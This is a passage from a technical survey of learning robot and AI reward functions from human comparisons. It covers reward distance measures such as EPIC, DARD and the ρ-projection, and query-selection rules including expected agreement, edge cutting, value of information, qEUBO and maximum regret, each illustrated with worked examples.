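The distance is 0 when the correlation is perfectly positive, 0.71 when there is none and 1 when it is perfectly negative. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either. *STARC* (2023) equivalently describes the distance as half the ordinary distance between the canonical rewards after each is divided by its overall size.

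### Leaving out impossible steps

EPIC's averages pair any state with any other, even when no single step could connect them. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a learned reward can be badly wrong about steps unlike any in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

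Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions:

C_T(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the robot could reach from s in one step, and S″ is a state it could reach from s′ in one step. The last term can still combine two states that aren't one step apart, but they will be close together. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC.

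Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a task where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls. They trained a neural network to imitate a shaped version of the true reward, and a policy trained on that network did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. But the EPIC distance between the network and the true reward was 0.69, about what it would be if the two were uncorrelated, while the DARD distance was 0.03. When the researchers included impossible steps in the network's training data, the EPIC distance fell to 0.01, so the network's errors on those steps had caused the high distance.

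In another experiment, with a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from comparisons led to an average return of 33, against 82 for a reward trained by imitation. The EPIC distance from the true reward was slightly smaller for the comparison reward (0.165) than for the imitation reward (0.182), even though the comparison reward was worse. DARD distances ranked the two correctly, at 0.064 for the comparison reward and 0.050 for the imitation reward, but the small difference barely reflects how much worse the comparison reward was.

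DARD requires the environment to respond to actions the same way after deployment as before. It also works poorly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as often happens when each step lasts a fraction of a second, because the distance then mostly reflects noise in the learned reward.

### The ρ-projection, which compares more than rankings

EPIC and DARD both need a reward for every step. The *ρ-projection* needs only returns. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, devised it for learning rewards from demonstrations. They take a demonstrated trajectory τ and a random set of others, τ′, with the same starting state and length, and compute

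ρ(τ) = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + Σ exp R(τ′))

Each reward function gives a demonstration a probability of being chosen from the whole set under the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula. Several demonstrations give a list of these probabilities, and the distance between two reward functions is the Euclidean distance between their lists. Potential shaping does not affect this distance if the trajectories are long enough, because they all start in the same state.

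Ellis and colleagues dispense with the demonstrations. They choose N trajectories that represent the target domain and list the probability of choosing each one:

ρ(R) = (exp R(ξ₁), …, exp R(ξ_N)) / Σ exp R(ξᵢ)

Balakrishnan and colleagues say that the projection can be read as a ranking function, and Ellis and colleagues describe it as comparing how two rewards rank trajectories, though they also mention that the magnitudes should match. The magnitudes matter a great deal. Returns of (0, 1, 2) give the list (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), while (0, 2, 4) gives (0.02, 0.12, 0.87). The two rankings are identical, but the distance is

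√(0.07² + 0.13² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.25

The distance is zero only if the returns under the two reward functions differ by a constant, because the ratio of any two entries is the exponential of the difference between their returns. The ρ-projection therefore corresponds to equality of choice probabilities, the finest equivalence in the first table, rather than to equality of rankings.

The next table gives three measures of the distance from (0, 1, 2). The Pearson column is the last step of EPIC applied directly to the returns.

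| Returns | Pairs in a different order | Pearson distance | ρ-projection distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5) | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 4) | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 5) | 0 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The ρ-projection places a reward that swaps A and B closer to the original than one that only doubles every return. Swapping poor trajectories barely changes the result. For example, (0, 1, 10) and (1, 0, 10) are only 0.0001 apart. A designer who cares about the whole ranking would do better to count the pairs in the wrong order. The ρ-projection suits a language model trained with a KL penalty better, because that model's best policy has the same exponential form and also depends on the scale of the reward.

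### When people judge decisions instead of returns

All these results about comparisons assume that people choose by return. Knox and colleagues think people judge the decisions in a clip instead. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because the scrape lowers the return of the second, while the crash in the first hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect most people would prefer the second clip.

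They therefore base the answer on the *regret* of each clip, which here means the expected return that its decisions gave up:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the expected return from acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the negative regret in place of the return.

This changes which rewards count as the same. In the earlier example, the risky action could win 11 or lose 10. If the win were worth only 9, an error-free person who judges by return would give the same answers, but one who judges by regret would not. With a win of 11, the safe action has a regret of 0.5, so the person judging by regret prefers the risky action even in a clip where it loses. With a win of 9, the risky action has a regret of 0.5, so they prefer the safe action even to a clip where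 the risky one wins.

Potential shaping, by contrast, lowers V*(s) and Q*(s, a) by the same amount, so it never changes a clip's regret. It can change the clip's return if the clip ends before the episode does. Error-free answers based on return can therefore distinguish some rewards that error-free answers based on regret can't, and vice versa.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify the optimal policies, whereas answers based on return sometimes don't. The two answer models are identical for complete trajectories that start in the same state in a deterministic environment. The choice between them matters when clips are short or outcomes are uncertain.

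In a simulated delivery task on a grid, the regret model predicted the choices of people recruited online better than the return model did, and led to better policies. This evidence comes from one simple task, in which people could probably tell good decisions from bad ones. The regret model also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to work out or approximate the best behaviour under every candidate reward.

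## The case for learning a reward only up to a chosen equivalence

Once a designer has decided which rewards count as equivalent, a program can use its questions to find the right group of rewards without working out which reward in that group is correct. Ellis and colleagues turned this idea into an acquisition function.

They argue that if the goal is to compare any two trajectories, a weight that affects only a few trajectories matters less than one that affects nearly all of them, even though both weights count equally towards the entropy of the belief.

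The mismatch can be larger when the source and target domains differ, because information gain takes no account of where the designer will use the reward. Ellis and colleagues give two reasons why a designer might learn a reward in one domain and use it in another. It is safer to learn a reward in simulation than on a real robot, and most people find it easier to compare the writing in two paragraphs than in two scientific articles.

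### Replacing the true reward with a second draw

The designer supplies an alignment metric f(R_w, R), which is higher when the learned reward R_w agrees better with the true reward R. The aim is to choose K questions so that, after the answers, the average of f over the belief is as high as possible:

E_w[ f(R_w, R) ]

The program can't compute this because it doesn't know R. Ellis and colleagues therefore put a second draw from the belief in place of the true reward:

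E_w,w′[ f(R_w, R_w′) ]

This is the *expected agreement* of the belief. It is high when two rewards drawn at random from the belief usually agree on whatever f measures, even if their weights are very different.

The justification for the replacement is that the belief should give high probability to the parameters that agree best with the true reward. This assumes a person with those parameters would answer questions much as the real person does. If the prior and the answer model are correct, the replacement is exact on average, because the belief then describes how likely each reward is to be the true one.

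If the answer model is wrong, the belief can settle on the wrong reward. Expected agreement then reaches its maximum because any two draws from the belief agree with each other, even though neither agrees with the person. Information gain has the same weakness, since entropy also falls when the belief concentrates on the wrong reward.

### Computing the score

The program plans one question at a time. For each candidate query Q, it averages the expected agreement after the answer over the two possible answers q:

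score(Q) = Σ_q P(q) · E_w,w′|q[ f(R_w, R_w′) ]

In this form the score is expensive. The inner average is over the belief *after* the answer, so the program would need a fresh sample of rewards for each answer to each candidate. That means 2,000 samples for 1,000 candidates. Bayes' rule avoids this. For a single draw,

P(w | q) = P(w) P(q | w) / P(q)

Two draws put P(q) in the denominator twice, and the P(q) at the front of the score cancels one of them. The result is

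score(Q) = Σ_q E_w,w′[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(R_w, R_w′) ] / P(q)

Both draws now come from the current belief, and P(q) is the average of P(q | w) over that belief. The program can use the same M samples for every candidate:

score(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_q [ Σ_w Σ_w′ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(R_w, R_w′) ] / Σ_w P(q | w)

The score weights each pair of rewards by the probability that both would produce the same answer. A question scores well if rewards that differ under f tend to produce different answers.

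The values of f don't depend on the question, so the program computes them once per round. With 100 samples, there are 4,950 pairs of different rewards. The program needs 10,000 products for each possible answer to each candidate question, while information gain needs about 100 terms. This is more arithmetic, but none of it requires finding the best trajectory for a reward.

### Three choices of f

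Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. Two of them are distances with a minus sign in front: the EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping and positive scaling, and the ρ-projection distance, which compares the probabilities of choosing each trajectory from a set. The other is based on log-likelihood:

f(R_w, R_w′) = g(w, w′) + g(w′, w)

g(w, w′) = Σ log P(the trajectory that w′ ranks higher | w)

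The sum runs over a set of test pairs. For each pair, the program finds the trajectory with the higher return under one reward and computes the probability that a person with the other reward would pick it. It then does the same with the two rewards swapped.

The designer chooses the test pairs to represent the target domain. If a person watches simulated motions but the reward is meant for a real robot, the queries come from the simulator and the test pairs from the robot.

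### An example with four rewards

Suppose the coffee robot's reward has two weights, a and b, each either +1 or −1. The sign of a represents whether the person wants the cup carried high or low, and the sign of b represents whether they want it far from the laptop or close to it. The four combinations are equally likely. The robot will work in a house without a laptop, so only a affects how it should rank trajectories there.

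The program can ask either of two questions. The height question compares two motions that differ only in height, by 1.39, so the answer indicates the correct value of a 80% of the time. The laptop question compares two motions that differ only in distance to the laptop, by 2.94, so the answer indicates the correct value of b 95% of the time. Let f be −1 when two rewards have different values of a, and 0 otherwise.

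For the height question, 8 of the 16 ordered pairs of rewards differ in a. In each of these pairs, a particular answer has probability 0.8 under one reward and 0.2 under the other, so the product of the two probabilities is 0.16. Averaging over all 16 pairs gives −0.08. Dividing by P(q) = 0.5 gives −0.16, and adding the same amount for the other answer gives −0.32.

A quicker way to see this is to calculate the probability that two draws of a differ. After the height question, the belief about a is 80/20, so the probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. After the laptop question, the belief is still 50/50, so the probability is 0.5.

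| Question | Information gain | Belief about a afterwards | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.28 bits | 80 / 20 | −0.32 |
| Laptop | 0.71 bits | 50 / 50 | −0.50 |

A program that maximises information gain asks about the laptop. One that maximises expected agreement asks about height.

The difference comes from what f counts, not from replacing entropy with agreement. If f were −1 whenever *either* sign differed, the height question would score −0.66 and the laptop question −0.55, so the program would ask about the laptop instead.

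The program using information gain loses one question by asking about the laptop, which is irrelevant. After one answer about the laptop, a second laptop question would have an information gain of only 0.17 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for the height question, so the program asks about height second and third. After three questions its expected agreement is −0.24, compared with −0.17 for the program that asked about height every time.

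The loss grows with the number of irrelevant features. With ten features like the laptop, each with its own 95% reliable question, the program would ask all ten questions before its first one about height.

### When information gain wastes questions

Ellis and colleagues give two reasons why learning every parameter can be wasteful: many parameters may produce the same reward, and many rewards may produce the same behaviour. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because information gain depends on the parameters only through the probabilities of the answers. If two settings of a neural network's parameters compute the same reward, they predict the same answer to every question, so no question gains information by separating them. The same is true of a constant added to every return. Such differences may keep the entropy of the belief high, but they don't affect which question the program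 picks.

Questions can therefore be wasted only when candidate rewards differ in a way that affects the answers to the available questions but doesn't matter in use. The clearest case is a feature, like the laptop, that varies in the source domain but not in the target domain.

Within a single domain, too, answers may contain information the designer doesn't need, such as the sizes of the reward gaps between trajectories when only their ranking matters. A weight may also matter for only a few unusual trajectories, and the program will build its queries from those trajectories if the answers are informative enough.

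*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) had already shown that the waste can be very large. In a version of its example, there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, and the designer needs to know only whether the last one is true. Each of 1,000 tests checks a different hypothesis and is never wrong, so the single test for the last hypothesis is enough.

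But every test gives the same amount of information about which hypothesis is true, so choosing by information gain alone gives no reason to start with the useful test. A program that chooses this way and runs the tests in order needs about 500 of them on average.

Most real cases are less clear-cut, because a feature can matter a little. Suppose the new house does have a laptop. Of the pairs the robot will have to rank, a share v differ only in height and the rest differ only in distance to the laptop. Let f be the negative of the share of these pairs that two rewards rank differently.

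The height question lowers expected disagreement by 0.18v, and the laptop question lowers it by 0.405(1 − v). The height question is better only if v is above about 0.69, so at v = 0.6 the program should ask about the laptop first, as it would under information gain.

This example also shows that choosing an equivalence doesn't determine which question is best. The equivalence is the same for every v strictly between 0 and 1, because two of the four rewards are equivalent only if both signs match, but the best question changes at v = 0.69. The designer has to decide how bad each kind of disagreement is, as well as which disagreements count.

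### What cancels when the program chooses

The log-likelihood f depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on how well they agree. Suppose a single test pair has a gap in return of 1 under reward w, and β = 1. The value of f between w and an identical copy is 2 log 0.73 = −0.63. Between w and a copy with all its weights doubled, it is log 0.73 + log 0.88 = −0.44, so f scores the doubled reward as a better match for w than the identical copy.

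This conflicts with two parts of the argument for the method. Ellis and colleagues explain that f reaches 0 once the program has identified the reward up to equivalence, but the log-likelihood f stays below 0 even for identical rewards. They also assume that the parameters with the highest f predict the real person's answers. But scaling up a reward that already ranks the test pairs correctly always raises this f, so the best-scoring parameters predict a person who never makes a mistake. Capping the length of the weight vector limits the problem.

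The effect on the choice of questions is smaller than this suggests, because part of f cancels. If x is β times the size of the gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

log P(worse trajectory) = log P(better trajectory) − x

So f splits into three parts:

f(R_w, R_w′) = h(w) + h(w′) − Σ β( |gap under w| + |gap under w′| )

Here h(w) is the sum of log P(better trajectory | w) over all test pairs. The last sum covers only the pairs that the two rewards rank differently.

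An answer may raise or lower the average of h over the belief, but the *expected* average after the answer equals the current average. This holds for any fixed function of one reward, because averaging the updated beliefs over the possible answers gives the current belief. The two h terms therefore add the same amount to every question's score and can't affect which question scores highest.

The remaining term is zero whenever two rewards pick the same winner in every test pair, whatever their scale. Ellis and colleagues describe the log-likelihood f as checking whether two rewards choose the same answer with the same probability. When researchers use f to choose questions, however, it checks only whether the rewards choose the same answer, and weights each disagreement by how strongly the two rewards favour their choices. It therefore corresponds to equality of rankings, a coarser equivalence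 than the one behind the ρ-projection. Scale matters again when researchers use log-likelihood to evaluate a learned reward, because no terms cancel in that case.

The same cancellation helps explain the claim that information gain is a special case of the new rule. Ellis and colleagues obtain it by setting

f = log P(w | all answers so far, including the new one)

This f does not depend on the second reward, so averaging over w′ cancels P(q) in the denominator. The score becomes the expected value of log P(w | q), which is the negative of the expected entropy after the answer. Maximising it is the same as maximising information gain.

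But this f changes with each answer, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge is a slight abuse of notation. If f used the belief from *before* the answer, it would be a fixed function of one reward, and every question would get the same score.

No fixed f gives information gain in general, because expected agreement under a fixed f is a sum of products of two probabilities, and entropy is not such a sum. The special case is correct, but it doesn't show that information gain measures agreement between two rewards.

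### A guarantee with conditions

Greedy selection by information gain has no known guarantee. Ellis and colleagues offer one for their greedy rule that holds if expected agreement is *adaptive monotone* and *adaptive submodular*. Under those conditions, after K questions the rule achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the improvement that the best possible plan would achieve.

The result comes from *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010). An objective is adaptive monotone if no question is expected to lower its value, whatever the answers so far. It is adaptive submodular if a question's expected benefit never rises as answers come in, a property information gain lacks. The theorem also covers a greedy program that asks more questions than the plan it is compared with. If the program asks ℓ questions, it achieves at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the value of the best plan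 with k questions, which is 86% when it asks twice as many.

Adaptive submodularity would also save computation. A question's old score would be an upper limit on its new one, so the program could skip any candidate whose old score was below the best new score found so far. Golovin and Krause found that skipping candidates this way made selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster in two sensor problems.

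Ellis and colleagues don't show that any of their three versions of f meets the conditions. They say that common acquisition functions in this field are not adaptive submodular, and cite earlier work for objectives that are.

The ρ-projection and EPIC versions meet the first condition. Both are Euclidean distances between vectors, up to a constant factor, and the average Euclidean distance between two draws never increases in expectation when a program learns something.

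The log-likelihood version can fail even this condition. Suppose there are three equally likely rewards and one test pair, whose gap in return is 5, 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the reward. The program asks a question that the person answers "A" with probability 0.9 if the gap is 0.1, and with probability 0.3 if it is 5 or −0.1. Leaving out the parts that cancel, expected agreement is −1.18 before the question.

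After "A" it is −0.46. After "B" it is −2.23, because the belief is then split mainly between the gaps of 5 and −0.1, and a disagreement between those two carries a large penalty. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is −1.34, which is worse than before the question.

The second condition fails even for the simple f in the four-reward example. Suppose a question compares two motions, one much higher and much further from the laptop than the other. A person with matching signs has a firm preference, but for a person with opposite signs the two differences cancel, so that person picks at random.

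When both signs are unknown, an answer moves the belief about a from 50/50 to 75/25 and lowers expected disagreement from 0.5 to 0.375, a gain of 0.125. If b is already known, the same question lowers expected disagreement from 0.5 to 0.333, a gain of 0.167. Learning b makes the question more valuable even though b is irrelevant to the target domain, and adaptive submodularity doesn't allow such an increase.

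### Equivalence class edge cutting

In 2010, Golovin and colleagues proposed *equivalence class edge cutting*, a rule that takes account of equivalence and is adaptively submodular. It assumes that each hypothesis predicts the result of every test with certainty, so a result rules out every hypothesis that predicted something else.

The method draws a line, or *edge*, between every two hypotheses in different classes. Each edge's weight is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A test cuts an edge when its result rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The method picks the test that cuts the most weight in expectation, and stops when no edges remain, because all surviving hypotheses are then in the same class.

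In the four-reward example, with error-free answers, the classes are the two values of a. Each reward with a = +1 has an edge to each reward with a = −1. These four edges each have weight 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Suppose the program can't ask about a directly, but can ask for b or whether a and b have the same sign. Neither answer alone gives any information about a, but together they determine it.

| Test | Fall in expected disagreement about a | Edge weight cut |
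|---|---|---|
| Reveals a directly | 0.50 | 4/16 |
| Reveals b, asked first | 0 | 3/16 |
| Reveals whether the signs match, asked first | 0 | 3/16 |
| Either of these two, asked after the other | 0.50 | 1/16 |

Learning b leaves one reward with a = +1 and one with a = −1, so it cuts three of the four edges. Edge cutting therefore gives the program a reason to ask a question whose answer doesn't yet reveal anything about a, while expected disagreement does not. Edge cutting also ranks the direct test higher when there is one. Volume removal scores all three opening tests equally, because each rules out half the rewards.

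The drawback is that edge cutting gives credit for information about b even when that information can't be used in any later question. It can still choose questions about irrelevant features, though in this example it ranks the relevant one higher.

Golovin and colleagues prove that a rule which ignores such combinations can do very badly. In their construction, each class has a binary number and comes in two versions. One test reveals the version. A second set of tests reveals the digits of the class number, one digit per test, but one version swaps every 0 and 1, so no digit helps until the version is known. Other tests each check a single class.

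With twenty digits there are about a million classes, and 21 tests are always enough. A greedy rule that scores tests only by the belief over classes gives no value to testing the digits or the version. At best it checks classes one at a time, so it needs more than 520,000 tests on average. This result applies to information gain about the *class*, which would otherwise be an obvious compromise between the two approaches, and to the rule of Ellis and colleagues for any f that depends only on the class. The construction is a worst case, and its tests are stranger than comparisons of two robot motions.

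Golovin and colleagues originally claimed that edge cutting needs, on average, at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best possible plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Their proof used a general theorem by Golovin and Krause. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama found an error in that theorem's proof, and Golovin and Krause replaced the bound with its square.

*Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then gave a counterexample to both versions of the general theorem. Both versions imply that the greedy rule should match the best plan on this problem, but its cost is at least 1.15 times as high. A computer search found another problem where the factor is at least 1.3. The original bound for edge cutting therefore no longer follows from the theorem.

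A weaker bound does hold. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a general result which, applied to edge cutting, gives at most

4(1 + 2 ln(1/p))

times the cost of the best plan. For the construction with twenty binary digits, this factor is about 120. Since 21 tests are enough for the best plan, edge cutting needs at most about 2,530 on average. That is far from 21, but much further from 520,000.

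Noise makes edge cutting hard to apply to human answers. The Bradley-Terry formula makes every answer possible under every reward, so no answer rules out a reward and no edge is ever cut. Golovin and colleagues address this by treating each possible complete list of answers as a separate hypothesis. Two lists belong to the same class if they would lead the designer to the same decision. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) also points out that even a full set of answers may leave the true reward uncertain. The goal is therefore to find the decision that the designer would make after seeing every answer.

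The number of lists doubles with each possible question, so 20 questions give about a million lists and 1,000 give 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With 1,000 questions, the bound allows edge cutting to need more than 5,500 times as many questions as the best plan. That bound is uninformative, because there are only 1,000 questions to ask.

Golovin and colleagues therefore also proposed EffECXTIVE, a fast approximation without the guarantee. It picks the test that most increases the expected sum of the hypotheses' squared probabilities. That sum is the probability that two independent draws from the belief are the same hypothesis, so EffECXTIVE is identical to the rule of Ellis and colleagues when each hypothesis is its own class and f is 0 for the same class and −1 for different classes. Ellis and colleagues' later rule extends EffECXTIVE to degrees of disagreement.

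Their experiment with EffECXTIVE used a task much like reward learning. The program showed simulated people pairs of lotteries with payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10, and used their choices to work out which of four economic theories best described them. The simulated answers followed the Bradley-Terry formula. With each theory's parameters fixed, EffECXTIVE identified the right theory significantly more accurately than information gain, which did better than random questions. But fixing the parameters made each theory a single hypothesis, with no irrelevant differences to ignore, so EffECXTIVE's advantage can't have come from equivalence.

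When the researchers also made the parameters uncertain, each theory became a group of hypotheses, and the program only had to find the right group. This is closer to the situation Ellis and colleagues consider. Both methods still did significantly better than asking random questions, but information gain was now slightly ahead. Golovin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of parameters made the theories harder to tell apart and violated some of the assumptions behind EffECXTIVE.

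## The case for asking only what decides the best behaviour

If the designer only needs the robot to carry out a good trajectory, a question is useful only if its answer could change which trajectory the robot picks. The question's *expected value of information* is how much its answer is expected to increase the total reward of the chosen trajectory. Researchers used this measure to choose questions about people's preferences long before Bıyık and colleagues applied information gain to robots.

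### Questions that could change a decision

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) wanted to advise pregnant women on prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. Good advice depends on how a woman feels about more than 70 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

Their program starts with a probability distribution over preferences, perhaps learned from earlier patients, and finds the course of action that is best on average. It then estimates how much the woman can expect to lose by following this course instead of the one that best suits her own preferences. If the expected loss is below a threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it asks her the question with the highest value of information and uses her answer to update the distribution.

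Each question offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the woman's feelings about different outcomes are independent, the most useful gamble to ask about always has odds at which two courses of action would be equally good. The program can therefore ignore gambles with any other odds.

For comparisons of trajectories, the value of a query Q is

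EVOI(Q) = Σ_q P(q) max_ξ E[R(ξ) | q] − max_ξ E[R(ξ)]

The first term is the average return of the best choice after the answer, and the second is the return of the best choice now. If the same trajectory is best after either answer, the two terms are equal and the question has no value, however much the answer reveals about the weights.

Suppose that there are three trajectories and three equally likely rewards, with these returns:

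| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Before the robot asks anything, A and B each have an average return of 6.33, and C has 4. Suppose the robot asks the person to compare A with C, and the person makes no mistakes. Under rewards 1 and 2 they pick A, and the robot can then expect a return of 9.5. Under reward 3 they pick C, which returns 10. The average over the three rewards is 9.67, so the question raises the expected return by 3.33. Comparing B with C raises it by the same amount, but comparing A with B raises it by only 0.33, because the robot learns nothing from the answer about whether C is best.

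If the person picks A over C, asking them to compare A and B would gain another 0.5. The designer might reasonably stop here, since the robot will already get at least 9 out of 10. A designer who wants the whole ranking would still need to ask, because rewards 1 and 2 rank A and B in opposite orders.

According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a program can safely ignore even relevant information if the improvement to the decision isn't worth the effort of asking. This may apply to asking the person to compare A with B.

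### The best pair to recommend is the best pair to ask about

Computing the value of information directly is slow, because the program has to search for the best trajectory after each possible answer to each candidate question. With 1,000 trajectories there are 499,500 pairs, each with two possible answers, so the program would have to compute about a billion expected returns to choose one question.

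Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut. Suppose the program had to recommend two trajectories and the person could keep the better one. The average return would be

E[ max(R(ξ₁), R(ξ₂)) ]

If the person makes no mistakes, the pair with the highest average also has the highest value of information. For A and C the average is (10 + 9 + 10) / 3 = 9.67, the same as before, but the program no longer has to search for the best trajectory after each answer.

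The proof in the journal version, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), has two steps. First, a pair of trajectories is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because the program can always follow the trajectory the person picked. Second, any question can be turned into a new pair by replacing each trajectory with the one the program would choose if the person picked that trajectory. The new pair, used as a recommendation, is worth at least as much as the old pair used as a question, because the person now picks the better of the two directly. No question can therefore be worth more than the best recommendation, since the replacement would then produce an even better recommendation.

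The replacement always uses trajectories the robot can carry out. So if people make no mistakes, a comparison involving an impossible trajectory is never worth more than the best comparison of possible ones. This limits what query synthesis can add, though only for a program that looks one question ahead and is meant to find a single good trajectory.

Viappiani and Boutilier also repeat the replacement as a quick way to search for a good pair, but this search can get stuck. If the program starts with A and B, the best choice is A after the answer "A" and B after the answer "B", so the pair never changes, even though its value is 6.67 and another pair has a value of 9.67.

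### qEUBO, and what happens when people make mistakes

*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same average as an acquisition function. The name stands for the expected utility of the best of q options. The belief is a Gaussian process, which gives a simple formula for the score of a pair.

The equivalence isn't exact when people make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, mistakes about a pair reduce expected return by at most about 0.28/β. The loss is largest when the returns differ by 1.28/β, where the person picks the worse trajectory 22% of the time. A wider gap makes each mistake worse but also rarer. Astudillo and colleagues show that the question qEUBO chooses is therefore within 0.28/β of the best possible one.

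That guarantee means little once little is left to gain. With β = 1, mistakes barely affect the comparison of A with C, but they reduce the value of the follow-up question about A and B from 0.5 to 0.23.

Scoring questions as if people made no mistakes also has an advantage, because it can keep a program asking when one answer would not change its decision but several might. Suppose the coffee robot's program is 90% sure that the person is cautious, and each answer is 80% reliable. One vote for the straight path would lower this to 69%, so the robot would take the detour whatever the answer. The exact value of the question is therefore zero, and a program that looks only one question ahead would not ask it. Yet two votes for the straight path would lower the probability to 36% and change the decision. qEUBO's score treats one answer as enough to settle the matter, so the program still asks.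 Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule also lets the program continue, because it depends on the expected loss, which is still above zero.

Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO with simulated answers on six problems, including choosing sushi and tuning an animation to look like fire. When each question compared two options, qEUBO beat every rival on five of the problems. One rival, MPES, chose the question that would give the most information about *which* option was best. The result supports aiming for value instead of information, but MPES relies on a difficult approximation that may have hurt its results. MPES was also slower, taking 13 to 25 seconds per question compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO.

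A second rival method used *expected improvement*, a popular rule that selects options likely to beat the current favourite. It did well early on but then stopped improving. Once the estimate of the favourite's value is precise, the rule avoids showing the favourite again, and comparing the other options with each other doesn't reveal whether any of them beats it. Astudillo and colleagues prove that this rule can fail to find the best option however many questions it asks. They also prove that qEUBO's regret falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions, under certain conditions and with a finite number of options.

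### Maximum regret, step by step

The value of information is an average over the belief, so a very costly mistake counts for little if it is unlikely. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, instead chose questions to reduce the largest loss that could result from not knowing someone's preferences. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, take a similar approach to robot motion. Their program works as follows:

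1. Draw a set of weight vectors at random and compute the best trajectory for each.
2. For every two weight vectors, compute the *mutual regret*: the return lost if the first is true and the robot acts on the second, plus the loss in the opposite case.
3. Multiply the mutual regret by the probability of each of the two weight vectors, given the answers so far.
4. Take the two weight vectors with the highest result, and ask the person to compare their best trajectories.
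5. Update the probabilities and go back to step 2. After the last question, average the weights and follow the best trajectory for that average.

As Ellis and colleagues write it, the score for weight vectors a and b, with best trajectories ξ_a and ξ_b, is

P(a) P(b) [ R_a(ξ_a) − R_a(ξ_b) + R_b(ξ_b) − R_b(ξ_a) ]

In the example with three rewards, the best trajectories are A, B and C respectively. The probabilities are all equal, so only the mutual regret matters.

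| Rewards | Question | Loss if the first is true | Loss if the second is true | Mutual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A against B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | A against C | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 and 3 | B against C | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The program asks about A and C. It has hardly any reason to ask about A and B, even though a ranking would depend on the answer, because mistaking reward 1 for reward 2 would make its behaviour only slightly worse.

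Wilde and colleagues themselves measure regret as a ratio of costs. Adapted for rewards, this becomes the fraction of the best return that the robot loses. The mutual regrets would then be 0.2, 2 and 1.8, and the program would choose the same question. The two versions can disagree in other cases. Doubling every return doubles the differences and leaves the fractions unchanged, while adding a constant to every return changes only the fractions.

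The rule also tends to produce easy questions, although it doesn't measure ease directly. Each trajectory is best under one of the two rewards and usually much worse under the other, so a person with either reward has a clear preference. Wilde and colleagues' simulated drivers answered these questions more reliably than those chosen by information gain.

The rule's weakness is that it uses only two weight vectors at a time, regardless of how many others agree with them. Suppose there are 99 equally likely samples. Under 49 of them the returns of A, B and C are (10, 6, 0), under another 49 they are (6, 10, 0), and under the last one they are (0, 0, 10). The mutual regret is 8 for A and B but 20 for A and C, so the program asks about C, which has a 1% chance of being best. With error-free answers, this question raises the expected return by 0.1, while comparing A with B raises it by 2.0.

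A designer who fears rare disasters may accept that. A designer who cares about average performance could instead use the negative of the mutual regret as f in Ellis and colleagues' rule, which averages over all pairs of rewards. The program would then ask about A and B.

Like Bıyık and colleagues, Ellis and colleagues object that the rule requires the best trajectory for any reward. Wilde and colleagues computed these trajectories in advance for 200 weight vectors in their driving tasks. The trajectories don't depend on the person's answers, so the program can reuse them. But the general-purpose optimiser sometimes returned a poor trajectory, so they had to check its results against the stored trajectories. For a robot that moved between places in a building, they needed a new set of trajectories for each start and destination.

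### Information about differences in return

Under maximum regret, the person always compares two complete trajectories, each the best for some reward. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) drop this restriction in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, IDRL, identifies two policies that might be best, then chooses the question that helps most to tell their returns apart. The question can be about a short clip or even a single state.

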